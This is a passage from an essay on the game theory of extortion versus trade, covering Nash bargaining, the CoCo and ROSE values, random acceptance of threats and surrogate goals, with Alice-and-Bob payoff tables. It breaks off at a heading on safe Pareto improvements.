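| Alice can't do harm | 5, 5 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| Alice can do harm | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

Being able to do harm is worth 2.5 units to each agent, whatever the other does. If preparing to do harm uses up half a unit, both will prepare and end up with 4.5 units instead of 5. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Agents who think alike could avoid this outcome the same way the twins in separate rooms do.

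Agents who can't rely on thinking alike may go further. Diffractor warns that sharing gains by a rule like this one encourages everyone to invent nastier and nastier ways to hurt their opponents, which they would use only to influence negotiations. Since each additional unit of harm Alice can threaten brings her half a unit, she should be willing to spend up to half a unit in advance to be able to threaten it. If Bob does the same, the split stays even, but both have used up resources and a failed negotiation becomes more dangerous.

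If Bob refuses on principle to make threats but Alice is willing to make them, he gets only 2.5. Agents with scruples can therefore lose a large part of their gains from trade even if nobody carries out a threat.

### Threats between groups with different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the same worry on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future. They consider how groups with different moral views might bargain over resources in a technologically advanced civilization. These groups could gain a great deal from trade. People who want a pleasant version of ordinary life could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could create a society whose members have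 both.

Threats could undermine this optimism. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her resources for purposes he doesn't value at all. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for something good, and if he refuses and she follows through, the animals suffer. They conclude that, whatever Bob chooses, he will likely see the world as worse than if Alice had never been there.

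Both answers use Alice's nonexistence as the baseline, but the own-plans baseline gives the same result here, as long as she has no interest in mistreating animals apart from the payment. The conclusion holds only if Alice does nothing but threaten Bob. If she also offered him a valuable trade, he might accept her terms and think the world better for having her in it, though worse than if she had traded without threatening him.

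Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small amount of executed threats could destroy much of the value of the future. In a footnote, they suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points, because the 1% produces harm equal to the good it could have done. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the harm outweighs the good from the other 99%, and the future is worse than nothing.

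Let *w* be the amount of harm that a unit of resources can do for each unit of good it could have done. If executed threats use a share *t* of resources, they lower the value of the future by *t* × (1 + *w*), which includes the loss of the good those resources would otherwise have done. Suppose trade between the groups increases the value of the future by 20%. Executed threats would cancel that gain by using 10% of resources if *w* is 1, or about 0.2% if *w* is 100.

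Placing heavy moral weight on bad things is one way to get a high *w*, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the possibility that some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would compensate for them. Alice's threat against Bob is an example, since she can do him 6 units of harm with 1 unit of resources. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness can still be very exposed to threats if suffering takes few resources to produce.

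When trade adds little, a small share of threats can outweigh the gains without a high *w*. If trade adds only 2%, executed threats that use 1% of resources cancel that gain when *w* is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect small gains from trade between groups that always want more resources and have very particular ideas of how to use them, since one group's best use is likely to be almost worthless to the other.

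They also describe moral views that count good and bad things separately and limit how much each can affect a future's value. Once a civilization has reached the limit for good things, producing more of them adds nothing. If the limits are equal in size and the future contains enough good and bad things to reach both, its total value is zero. This can happen even if bad things don't weigh more than good things.

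Other parts of the argument don't depend on *w*. A victim of pure extortion who dislikes the threatened harm loses whether he pays or refuses, even if he gives harm no extra weight. And a group that won't make threats can lose most of its resources to groups that will, even if no threat is carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to threaten, which would make this kind of loss worse.

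The least certain figure is *t*, which could be close to zero among agents that predict one another well. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how many threats groups would carry out. They say they haven't studied the subject in depth and that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help groups trade. But the ability to make binding promises could also help Alice commit to a threat.

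### Harm for leverage and harm as a by-product

If Alice were already running cruel farms because they were profitable, paying her to close them would be a trade, like paying a neighbor who loves loud music to turn it down.

Bob can't tell from his payoff alone whether a deal was such a trade or was made under threat. Suppose Alice makes the thing he hates because she likes it. Her own plans then leave her at 0 and Bob at −6, and the deal is still worth 10 in total. Nash's formula gives her 8 and him 2. That is slightly less than the 2.5 he got under the threat, because here Alice loses nothing if negotiations fail. But compared with no interaction, Bob gains 8 from the innocent deal, while the deal under threat gains him 2.5 and leaves him 2.5 short of an equal split.

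Diffractor proposes asking whether Alice's fallback would be her best response if negotiations broke down. If it would be, Bob should take it seriously as a disagreement outcome. If she chose it only because he hates it and she expects him to give in, he has reason to be suspicious of it. When negotiations fail, Alice will regret having committed to a costly threat, but she won't regret a fallback that was simply her own plan.

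A reader of Diffractor's post was uncomfortable with this reasoning because it judges the fallback from the point where negotiations have already failed. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can sensibly commit to a fallback it would dislike carrying out, if the commitment improves its results overall. Agents that can make deals without meeting choose their policies this way. The objection is right about what Alice might do, so Bob should expect −6 if he refuses. But that is his disagreement outcome, and his no-interaction outcome is still 0, because Alice would never have chosen that fallback if she hadn't expected it to influence him.

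The same reader raised another problem, which he did not think was very strong. If only sincere fallbacks count, agents have a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Alice could make herself enjoy producing the thing Bob hates, and producing it would then genuinely be her best response if negotiation failed. This goes further than imitating someone who would do the harm anyway, because Bob could predict her perfectly and still find no insincerity. Bob would have to ask why she acquired the preference. If she did it to improve her bargaining position, the harm is leverage, and he should set his baseline by her earlier preferences.

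### Threats between distant universes

Treutlein considers how Nash's model would apply to agents in different universes who cooperate because they think alike. He defines a threat point as a disagreement outcome where no agent could improve its share of the final bargain by switching to a different fallback. In one of his games, carrying out the threat sets the threatener back as much as it would Alice, and does the same harm to the other player. The payoffs below treat Alice as the player with the threat and keep the game's original scale, on which each player gets 3 without interaction instead of 0.

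| Outcome | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Each pursues their own goals | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargain without the threat | 4 | 4 |
| Threat carried out | −3 | 2 |
| Nash bargain under the threat | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The same threat that left Bob with a mixed offer in the 10-unit example is extortion here. He gets 2.5, which is less than he would have if neither had taken the other into account. Alice's threat is no worse than before, but an equal bargain adds only 1 unit for each of them, so Bob ends up below his starting point if the threat moves him more than 1 unit below that bargain.

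Treutlein proves that agents who only take their own decisions as evidence about others could end up in such a bargain. The bargain under threat is a dependency equilibrium, meaning there is a consistent set of beliefs under which each agent's part in the bargain is its best choice, given what that choice indicates about the others. Bob might believe, for example, that if he went along with the bargain Alice would too, and that if he didn't she would do the harm. This is a weak recommendation, because any outcome that leaves every agent better off than pursuing its own goals is also a dependency equilibrium.

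Treutlein gives two reasons for doubting that threats should set the terms of a trade. First, the threat point assumes agents can commit to actions they would rather not carry out, which humans often can't do credibly. Second, rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. He argues that an agent facing a committed threat should not use the threatened outcome to measure the gains from trade. He thinks it plausible that threats matter even less between agents that never communicate.

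His advice about measuring gains agrees with the test's baseline. But it tells Bob how to evaluate the bargain and doesn't prevent Alice from committing to the threat. If she could commit and expected Bob to use the threatened outcome as his baseline, she would still gain from the threat.

Harm as a by-product is harder to exclude. Treutlein describes three agents, here called Alice, Bob and Carol. If each pursues their own goals, Alice and Bob get 5 units each, and Carol gets 15 because she benefits from what the other two do for themselves. But if Alice and Bob both work on a goal they share, they get 8 each and Carol gets 5. She loses 10 units, although nobody is trying to hurt her or get anything from her.

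All three could agree to a different plan that gives Alice and Bob 6 each and Carol 17. Everyone would be better off than with no deals, but Alice and Bob would not accept 6 when they can get 8 without Carol.

Treutlein's game doesn't include payments. If it did, Carol could offer Alice and Bob slightly more than 2 units each to join the plan, which would leave her with just under 13. She would have 15 if nobody made any deals, and compared with that, she loses by paying and loses more by refusing, which is the pattern of extortion. But if Alice and Bob dealt only with each other, she would have 5. Against that baseline, she gains almost 8 by paying and loses nothing by refusing, which is the pattern of a trade. The second comparison is the better guide for her because Alice and Bob would work on their shared goal even if she couldn't pay them, so a policy of refusing would not protect her.

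Treutlein suggests a disagreement outcome that reflects this. Each agent assumes that the others will make the deals among themselves that are worst for it, as long as those deals are efficient for the agents who make them. Carol's disagreement payoff is then 5. The rule also excludes a threat like Alice's, because an action that loses her 1 unit and helps none of her partners is not efficient. But it would allow a harmful action that lost her nothing, since she would do equally well with or without it.

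## Rules that leave threats unrewarded

Bob gains 2.5 units by taking the mixed offer, but if Alice can predict that he will take it, she has a reason to attach a threat to every deal she proposes. He can guard against this by asking what would happen if she knew his answer in advance.

### Being known to refuse

A commenter on Armstrong's post about extortion proposed roughly this definition: the target of extortion is better off if others know that it won't give in, while a trading partner is better off if others know that it will accept. This definition compares two reputations that the target might have, whereas the conditions in *extortion and trade negotiations* compare surrender and resistance with a default.

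One reply was that this reintroduces the default, since it still depends on what would have happened otherwise. The answer was that the target should imagine changes in its own behavior, or in what others believe about its behavior. This suits Bob because he only has to predict how the real Alice would respond to each policy he might adopt, rather than imagine an Alice who never thinks about deals.

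The table gives Bob's payoff under three policies, assuming that Alice makes a demand only when she predicts that it will work.

| Proposal | Bob accepts it | Bob refuses every deal | Bob refuses anything worse than an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade (5 each) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Extortion | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice keeps 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed offer | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

The trade and the extortion are classified as expected. The demand for 9 and the mixed offer both look like trades if Bob's only alternative is to refuse every deal, because he would then get 0. They look like extortion if he can be known to insist on an equal split, because he would then get 5.

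Another comment in the same discussion reveals a problem with the incentive version. Its writer would like trading partners not to commit to taking 90% of the gains, but would also like them not to commit to taking 10%. Even if Alice asked for only 1 of the 10 units, Bob would do better if she knew he would hold out for 9.5. Without some limit, the incentive version treats any share for Alice as extortion, and she could say the same about any share for Bob. Bob therefore needs a standard of fairness, as he did in hard bargaining.

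If his standard is an equal split, he can divide each demand into a part he is willing to reward and a part he isn't. The demand for 9 gives Alice 4 units more than an equal split, and the mixed offer gives her 2.5 more. In both cases he wants her to expect 5 units and to gain nothing by pushing for more. Whether she is insisting or threatening no longer affects what he should reward, but it still affects how much he risks by refusing.

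In an older discussion of blackmail, a commenter described the same incentives by what each kind of partner is encouraged to invest in. Cooperating with a blackmailer encourages him to dig up more dirt or kidnap a relative, while buying from a trader encourages her to stock more of what the buyer wants. The commenter compared the blackmail victim to an addict, who would most like not to be addicted but, once addicted, would rather take the drug than go without. Similarly, Bob would most like not to be threatened, but once Alice has threatened him, he would rather pay than refuse. With a policy of refusing, he gives up the option of paying, his second-best outcome, to make it more likely that he isn't threatened at all.

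The incentive version can also favor people who deserve no protection. Suppose a woman will kick, scratch and call for help if a thief grabs her purse. The thief would do better if the woman knew that resistance wouldn't stop him, so a definition based only on this advantage would class her as an extortionist. A child who throws tantrums until a parent buys a toy fits the same pattern. The commenter who raised these cases distinguished them by rights, since the woman is keeping her own property and the child is demanding something new. The accept comparison gives the same result without a theory of rights, because a parent who gives in has paid for a toy, while a thief who gives in leaves with what he had when he arrived.

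The value of a reputation for refusing threats also depends on the audience. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threat's effects on other agents can matter if the parties expect to make or face threats again, and that these effects can make extortion more or less attractive. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers an audience whose members have different standards of fairness. An agent can then push hard in some deals as long as the rest of the audience doesn't find its demands excessive, and targets have a reason not to make their own standards too strict. Armstrong expects these judgments to average out to a rough consensus. Agents that never communicate would have to predict that average.

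### Two ways to recognize leverage

Bob can use his fairness standard to decide what to reward, but he would still like to know whether Alice's plan exists only to put pressure on him. Commenters on these problems have suggested two criteria. An action is extortion under the first if it uses up resources only to improve the actor's bargaining position at someone else's expense, and a threat under the second if the actor does it because the other party dislikes it.

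| Action | Uses resources only for leverage | Done because the other party dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice spends 1 unit on making the thing Bob hates | Yes | Yes |
| Alice makes it at no cost | No | Yes |
| Alice courts a partner she doesn't want, to impress Bob | Yes | No |
| A landlord evicts a tenant to rent to someone who will pay | No | No |
| Bob rejects 4 units to discourage low offers | No | Yes |

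The resource criterion identifies waste, so it is useful for designing rules for a whole society. The commenter who proposed it applied it to Armstrong's photographer, who sells pictures back to adulterous couples. The law could make the photographer liable or leave couples to take precautions, whichever avoids more waste. Ideally, it would assign rights to match the deal the parties would otherwise have had to negotiate. Others replied that nobody may know in advance what that deal would be. The commenter thought it clear that negotiations would end with no Soviet missiles in Cuba, but critics doubted this, given the American missiles in Turkey.

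For Bob, the main weakness of the resource criterion is that it misses threats that use no resources. If Alice can harm him by 6 units without using any, she wastes nothing by planning to do it. The criterion also flags some things that don't harm him, such as Alice's talks with a partner she doesn't want.

The purpose criterion covers free threats, but it needs a clear meaning for "because." One reader objected that an agent's source code "just does stuff" and asked what it could mean for it to act on purpose. The reply used the example of builders who route a space highway through an inhabited planet. If they do so because that is the shortest route, they are not threatening anyone, even if the inhabitants object. If they would have gone around had the inhabitants not minded losing the planet, they are harming them on purpose. Bob can apply this test to Alice by predicting whether she would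 still make the thing if he didn't care about it. She wouldn't, because it is of no use to her.

The reader then pointed out that people reject low offers in the ultimatum game to penalize the proposer. Such a rejection makes sense only because the proposer wants the money, so it seems to meet the purpose criterion. The person defending the criterion couldn't say whether it did. The refuse comparison can distinguish a rejection from a threat, because Bob's rejection only returns Alice to 0, while her threat would push him below 0.

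Both criteria give an unexpected answer for some ordinary sales. A comment on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes nineteenth-century railways that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that more people would buy second-class tickets. It compares them with software whose makers add restrictions and then charge to remove them. In both cases the seller works to make its own product worse because customers dislike the result. Yet a third-class passenger is still better off than with no railway, so the sale passes the test. The benches are a way of bargaining for a larger share of the gain from the journey.

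Alice could also hide her purpose by delegating. A company can staff its complaints line with people who sincerely refuse refunds because they have no authority to give them. The company chose this arrangement for its effect on customers, so a customer deciding whether to hold out has to consider the company's reasons as well as the employee's.

### Accepting a threatened deal at random

Bob can sometimes accept the mixed offer without rewarding the threat, by accepting at random as he did with low offers in hard bargaining. If he accepts with probability *a*, Alice's expected payoff is 7.5*a* − (1 − *a*). When *a* is below 12/17, or about 71%, this is less than the 5 she would get without making a threat.

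At that rate Bob averages about 0, much better than the −6 he would get if he always refused and Alice carried out her threat.

| Bob's policy | If Alice responds to his policy | If she threatens him regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept with probability just under 12/17 | 5 | About 0 |
| Refuse every threat | 5 | −6 |

Bob does better accepting threats at random than always accepting them, as long as fewer than half of the agents he deals with would threaten him however he responds. Always refusing beats always accepting only if that share is below about 23%. Bob can therefore be less sure that threateners respond to incentives if he accepts at random than if he always refuses.

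By the same calculation, Bob should almost always refuse pure extortion. Alice gets 8 if Bob pays, −1 if he refuses and 0 if she makes no threat, so he has to pay less than one time in nine to make the threat unprofitable on average. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about 5.7 units on average, slightly less than the 6 he would lose by always refusing.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each loses 100 if they crash, and both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. They can get 2 each on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver threatens the other by committing to going straight, the target can swerve about 97% of the time and still leave the threatener with less than 2 on average. The target can give in this often because a crash would be so bad for the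 threatener.

Bob's acceptance rate depends only on Alice's payoffs. If she threatened him with 60 units of harm instead of 6, with the same demand and the same payoffs for herself, he would still accept just under 12/17 of the time. But he would expect to lose about 16 units, because each refusal would be so much worse for him. Random acceptance would then beat always accepting only if fewer than about 12% of agents threatened him regardless of his policy. Random acceptance removes Alice's reason to threaten, however large the harm, but doesn't limit what Bob loses if she threatens him anyway.

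To use the rule, Bob must know what Alice would get if he accepted, if he refused, and if she made no threat. What she would get without a threat depends on what he considers fair. A mistake about how much she would lose if he refused can make threats profitable. If Bob believes she would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat when she would lose nothing, he will accept about 71% of the time instead of two thirds, and she will average about 5.3. Alice therefore gains by exaggerating her loss. Under Nash's formula, she would gain by understating it, because her share grows as her loss from a disagreement shrinks.

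One version of this advice is to refuse any threat from an agent whose payoffs are unknown. A critic objected that a driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, which has no payoffs. The reply was that swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. As with the robot programmed to hold out for $9, Bob has to know whether Alice became unresponsive in order to get more.

This doesn't guarantee that agents who predict one another will avoid threats, because threateners have as much reason to be stubborn as targets do. Another critic noted that targets could gain an advantage by cooperating with each other, but that other asymmetries might favor threateners.

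### Why the CoCo value rewards threats

Random acceptance takes Alice's offer as given. A bargaining solution instead specifies the division that both agents should expect, so Bob could use one as his standard. Diffractor wrote a sequence of posts looking for a solution that gives agents less reason to find new ways to hurt each other.

The sequence begins with Kalai and Kalai's CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, which gives Alice 7.5 and Bob 2.5 when she can make her threat. For larger groups, the value depends on every way of splitting the players into two opposing coalitions, each trying to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. An agent that invents a terrible weapon improves the results of every coalition it might join, so its share rises even though nobody uses the weapon.

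The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain set of conditions, so any other solution must violate at least one of them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* rejects the condition that having more available actions never leaves a player worse off. In chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, and any sensible opponent will swerve. If she gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time.

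The argument that leads to the CoCo value depends on this condition. Suppose that Alice's only action is to make the thing Bob hates, and that Bob has a button that would give her 7.5 and him 2.5. He would press it. Under the disputed condition, giving Alice back all her other actions can't reduce her payoff. Taking away Bob's button then changes nothing, because the two could reach the same result in other ways. So Alice must still get at least 7.5. The same reasoning from Bob's side gives him at least 2.5, which uses up the whole 10 units.

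Diffractor objects that Bob might well pay an Alice who couldn't avoid harming him, but that this gives him no reason to pay one who could do something else. An Alice with no other action is like the neighbor who will play loud music whatever Bob does. If she has alternatives, paying her rewards her for choosing the harm.

Under the first replacement, agents who fail to reach a deal fall back on a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan, possibly guided by a shared random signal, that neither could improve on by departing from it alone. A deal splits the gain over this fallback equally. Once talks had failed, Alice would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by making the thing Bob hates, so the fallback plan can't include it. In the simple example, the fallback gives each agent 0, and a deal splits the 10 units equally.

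Many games have a range of correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a coalition could achieve alone, because this depends on whether the outsiders fight one another or form their own coalitions. One reader suggested letting the agents bargain over the fallback, and then over the fallback for that bargaining, in the hope that each step would narrow the range. Another suggested using what actually happens when negotiations fail as the fallback, but acknowledged that nobody observes this when they succeed.

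### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose his favorite action is worth $41 to him, but another would create more total value for the two of them. Alice pays him just enough that he ends up with $41.01 by choosing the better action, and she keeps the rest of the gain. If Bob has a gun but would gain nothing by shooting her, having the gun doesn't increase her payment.

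Splitting the gain equally might seem fairer. But if Bob were almost indifferent between two actions, a tiny change in his preferences could switch his favorite and greatly change what Alice gets. Diffractor wanted payoffs to change smoothly with preferences. For this simple case, Diffractor also showed that the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- Neither agent gets less than it could guarantee by itself.
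- The agents don't waste any available gain.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
- Bob never loses by having more actions.
- Free, unconditional power to destroy the other's utility changes nothing.

When both agents can act, the calculation averages the results of two hypothetical games, one in which Alice moves first and one in which Bob does. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each help the other, and that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 7. If both help, each gains 5, for the usual surplus of 10.

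If Alice moves first, she can withhold her help and pay Bob 2 units to help her. Bob ends up with 0, the same as if he did nothing, and Alice gets 5. Bob then proposes that they both help, with Alice getting the 5 units she could have extracted and Bob keeping the other 5. The result is the same if Bob moves first, so the ROSE value gives them 5 each.

In general, let *T* be the largest total Alice and Bob can produce, and let each agent's *E* be the most that agent could extract by moving first. Alice gets half of (*T* + her *E* − Bob's *E*), and Bob gets the rest. This looks like Nash's formula with the disagreement payoffs replaced by what each agent could extract. For each move Alice could make, Diffractor takes the largest total that Bob's reply could produce and subtracts what Bob would get by replying selfishly. Alice's *E* is the largest of these differences.

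Now suppose Alice can add the thing Bob hates to any of her moves, which lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 6. If she does, the available total falls by 7 and Bob's selfish payoff falls by 6, so she can extract 1 unit less. She gains nothing by adding it, and the split remains 5 and 5.

Diffractor proves that every player's ROSE value stays the same when players are given buttons that destroy up to a fixed amount of any other player's utility. Pressing a button doesn't lower the presser's own utility, and players can do it alongside any ordinary move. The limits can differ, so one player may have a powerful button and another a useless one. The proof relies on the fact that a button pressed alongside every move lowers the target's selfish payoff by as much as it lowers the total.

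The theorem means that agents who divide their gains by the ROSE value have no reason to acquire such buttons. It doesn't show that agents must adopt the ROSE value, or that someone who already has a button won't press it. Diffractor had not derived the solution from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

Extending the calculation to larger groups caused another problem, because treating coalitions as two large players and averaging their results gave some agents less than they could guarantee by themselves. Diffractor's example is a group house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. The calculation counts the bomb as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The bomb is a burden to nearly every coalition, so its share is only slightly above −1. It can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it explodes. The final version puts all the players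 in random order and lets each claim the extra value it brings to those before it, with rules that ensure every player gets at least what it could guarantee by itself.

Diffractor also adapted the idea to ordinary bargaining, where the parties must agree on an outcome or accept a fixed disagreement outcome. Any deal the adapted version recommends is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss in which the winner chooses the outcome and the loser can still walk away. If the parties have settled on terms and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree, they should keep the same terms, unless the old disagreement outcome was limiting what one of them could ask for.

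The exception matters for Bob. If he and Alice can only divide the 10 units, the winner of the coin toss takes all 10 whether a refusal would leave Bob at 0 or −6, so each still gets 5 on average. But if Bob can also hand over resources of his own, Alice can take 16 if she wins, leaving him at −6. If Bob wins, he can take 11 and leave her at −1. On average, Alice gets 7.5 and Bob gets 2.5, the same as under the mixed offer. This bargaining rule therefore protects Bob only when there is a limit on what Alice could make him give up.

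### The baker who can only sell bread or bin it

A critic of the ROSE value imagines that Bob is a baker who has already made some bread. He can give it to Alice or throw it away, and he doesn't care which. Under the ROSE value, Alice should pay him $0.01. The critic asks how an honest baker could make a profit at that price.

If the bread is worth $6 to Alice, the CoCo value gives Alice and Bob $3 each. The ROSE value gives her all but a cent, because Bob gains nothing by throwing the bread away, so the calculation treats doing so like pressing a button that destroys $6 of her utility. Under the two comparisons with no interaction, however, Bob's refusal to supply Alice is not a threat, because she would have had no bread without him.

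The critic also gives a partial answer. Before baking, Bob can phone Alice and tell her that the ingredients cost $1. If she is sure she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $1.01 either way, or $2.02 only if she does. If Alice can make such commitments, she will cover Bob's costs, since otherwise he won't bake. But this only keeps Bob from losing money. When she is sure to want the bread, the deal creates a surplus of $5, and Bob's profit is still one cent.

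Bob can get more if he can make the sale conditional, for example with a machine that hands over the bread only for $6 and otherwise throws it away. If he moves first, he can get the full $6 for bread he has already baked. If Alice moves first, she can still get it for almost nothing. Averaging the two cases gives each of them $3. This agrees with Diffractor's claim that ROSE bargaining sets a price of $9 for an object worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other.

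### Threats that depend on the answer

The conditional action that lets the baker charge a fair price also allows some threats. The destruction buttons reduce Bob's payoff whatever he does, but Diffractor acknowledges that an agent can still profit from an action that harms the other party only when that party does something the agent dislikes.

Suppose Alice has a machine that will make the thing Bob hates unless he helps her. If she moves first with the machine, Bob ends up at −2 if he helps her for nothing and at −6 if he refuses. His selfish reply is now to help, so she can extract 7 instead of 5. Bob then proposes that they both help and keeps the remaining 3. If he moves first, they still get 5 each, so on average Alice gets 6 and he gets 4.

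The table compares the two solutions as the harm grows. Making the thing lowers Alice's payoff by 1 unit in every case, and each entry lists her payoff first.

| What Alice can do to Bob | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 6 units of harm, whatever he does | 7.5, 2.5 | 5, 5 |
| 60 units of harm, whatever he does | 34.5, −24.5 | 5, 5 |
| 6 units of harm unless he helps | 7.5, 2.5 | 6, 4 |
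| 60 units of harm unless he helps | 9.5, 0.5 | 6, 4 |

Under the ROSE value, raising the conditional harm from 6 to 60 does not increase Alice's payoff. Her payoff depends on what she can make Bob do for her, and 7 is the most she could get from his help without a payment. In Diffractor's example, a threat would gain its maker $10 and cost the target $100. The target pays $10 to stop it and keeps the rest of the surplus. If Bob had a machine like Alice's, each could extract 7 by moving first, and the average would return to 5 each.

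One reader thought some of these payments were reasonable. If an agent finds an action worth $10 to itself, the reader argued, it should gain $10, and others can fairly pay it that much not to act. The reader also saw a homeowner's defense of his gold as a conditional threat, because it makes stealing worse for the thief, and didn't want a solution that led thieves to ignore that defense.

The defense works for an agent that wants the action for its own sake, like the neighbor who loves loud music, but not for Alice's machine, which is worth something to her only because it makes Bob help her for nothing. The ROSE value doesn't distinguish her machine from the baker's, because both make a bad result depend on the other party's answer. Bob can distinguish them by comparing a refusal with no interaction. A customer who refuses the baker's price is left without bread, as she would have been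 anyway, but if Bob refuses to help Alice, he ends up 6 units worse off than if she had ignored him.

In a later comment, Diffractor reported a new solution that seemed to withstand conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Diffractor then found another that provably withstands them, but said it still needed a lot of work.

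## Surrogate goals: threats that no longer destroy value

Random acceptance and the ROSE value are meant to leave Alice with no reason to threaten. If she threatens anyway and Bob refuses, he still ends up at −6. A surrogate goal makes a carried-out threat nearly harmless to Bob, but leaves Alice's reason to threaten unchanged.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives the example of an agent who decides to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. For Bob, it would work as follows:

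1. Before anyone threatens him, Bob adopts the goal of preventing the sphere and treats it as being as bad as the thing he hates.
2. Alice predicts that he would give in to a threat to make the sphere as readily as to a threat to make the thing he hates.
3. If the sphere would take slightly less of her resources to make, she threatens him with the sphere.
4. If Bob gives in, he pays what he would have paid anyway. If he refuses and she goes ahead, the result is a platinum sphere.

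In the earlier extortion example, Bob lost 3 units by giving in and 6 by refusing. Suppose he would really lose only 0.1 units from the sphere, and that he gives in to either threat 80% of the time. The table shows Bob's payoffs by his original values and leaves out Alice's small saving on the sphere.

| | Alice threatens what Bob hates | Alice threatens the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Bob if he gives in | −3 | −3 |
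| Bob if he refuses | −6 | −0.1 |
| Alice if he gives in | +8 | +8 |
| Alice if he refuses | −1 | −1 |
| Bob on average | −3.6 | −2.42 |
| Alice on average | +6.2 | +6.2 |

### Paying without the destruction

Bob originally lost an average of 3.6 units, 2.4 from payments and 1.2 from carried-out threats. The surrogate goal removes nearly all of the 1.2 but none of the 2.4, so Alice extracts as much as before. Carrying out the threat now destroys 1.1 units of their combined value instead of 7. A threat can therefore extract value while destroying little, and someone who identified threats by destroyed value would mostly miss this one.

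The surrogate also changes the refuse comparison. If the sphere did Bob no harm, he would get −3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. This is the pattern of a bad offer, so under the test he should refuse. But if he refused for that reason, Alice would go back to threatening the thing he hates. To keep her threatening the sphere instead, he has to include his adopted goal in the comparison and respond as if refusing would lose him 6.

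With a surrogate goal, the mixed offer gives Bob 2.5 if he accepts and −0.1 if he refuses, almost the same as when Alice simply insists on 7.5 units. She still gets 2.5 more than an equal split, but he risks much less than he would without the surrogate. The failure rate above which he is better off not interacting with her rises from about 29% to about 96%.

Baumann notes that an agent can combine a surrogate goal with other defenses against extortion. If Bob accepts the mixed offer just under 12/17 of the time, he averages about 0 against an Alice who threatens him regardless, but about 1.7 if she aims the threat at the sphere.

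Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation the target would secretly welcome. Bob could adopt the goal of preventing something that is good by his original values, so carrying out the threat would leave him above 0. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle.

### Keeping the sphere the better target

The scheme depends on Bob responding to the two threats in nearly the same way. If he gives in less readily to the threat about the sphere, Alice will threaten him with what he hates instead, while giving in more readily makes him a more profitable target than before.

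Baumann recommends a change that leaves threats about as attractive as they were. If Bob made them less attractive, threateners might punish him to discourage such changes, and they would target his original goals. Baumann therefore suggests adopting the surrogate before any tougher defense, so that it deflects this punishment too. Keeping threats about as attractive is hard because the price of platinum could change and some threateners can get it more easily than others. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the parties usually won't know exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are.

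Alice must also be unable to threaten both goals with one action. If Bob wants to survive and adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests making the surrogate harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that she can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead. If Bob's relatives also want him to live but have adopted different surrogates, Alice can pressure the whole family by threatening his life, but only Bob by threatening to create a sphere.

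Baumann chose a surrogate that almost never occurs naturally so that Bob would rarely have to think about it except when threatened. A surrogate goal that stayed dormant until someone threatened Bob would be more elegant, but he would then have to distinguish threats from positive-sum trade, which Baumann calls "quite difficult". A permanent surrogate goal works without that distinction, which is the one the test is supposed to provide.

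Alice has to believe that Bob really cares about the sphere. But if he does care, he has a reason to hide it, since anyone who finds out can use it to threaten him. Baumann expects this problem to ease if agents can run faithful simulations of each other. He also points out that an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can choose to respond to certain threats as if it had changed its goals, without actually changing them.

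A distant Alice would have to predict which object Bob chose. If she can simulate him in detail, she will find the 42.82 cm sphere, but if she only reasons about how agents like him tend to behave, she cannot guess it. In that case she would threaten the thing he hates, and the surrogate would neither help him nor make things worse.

### Safe Pareto improvements

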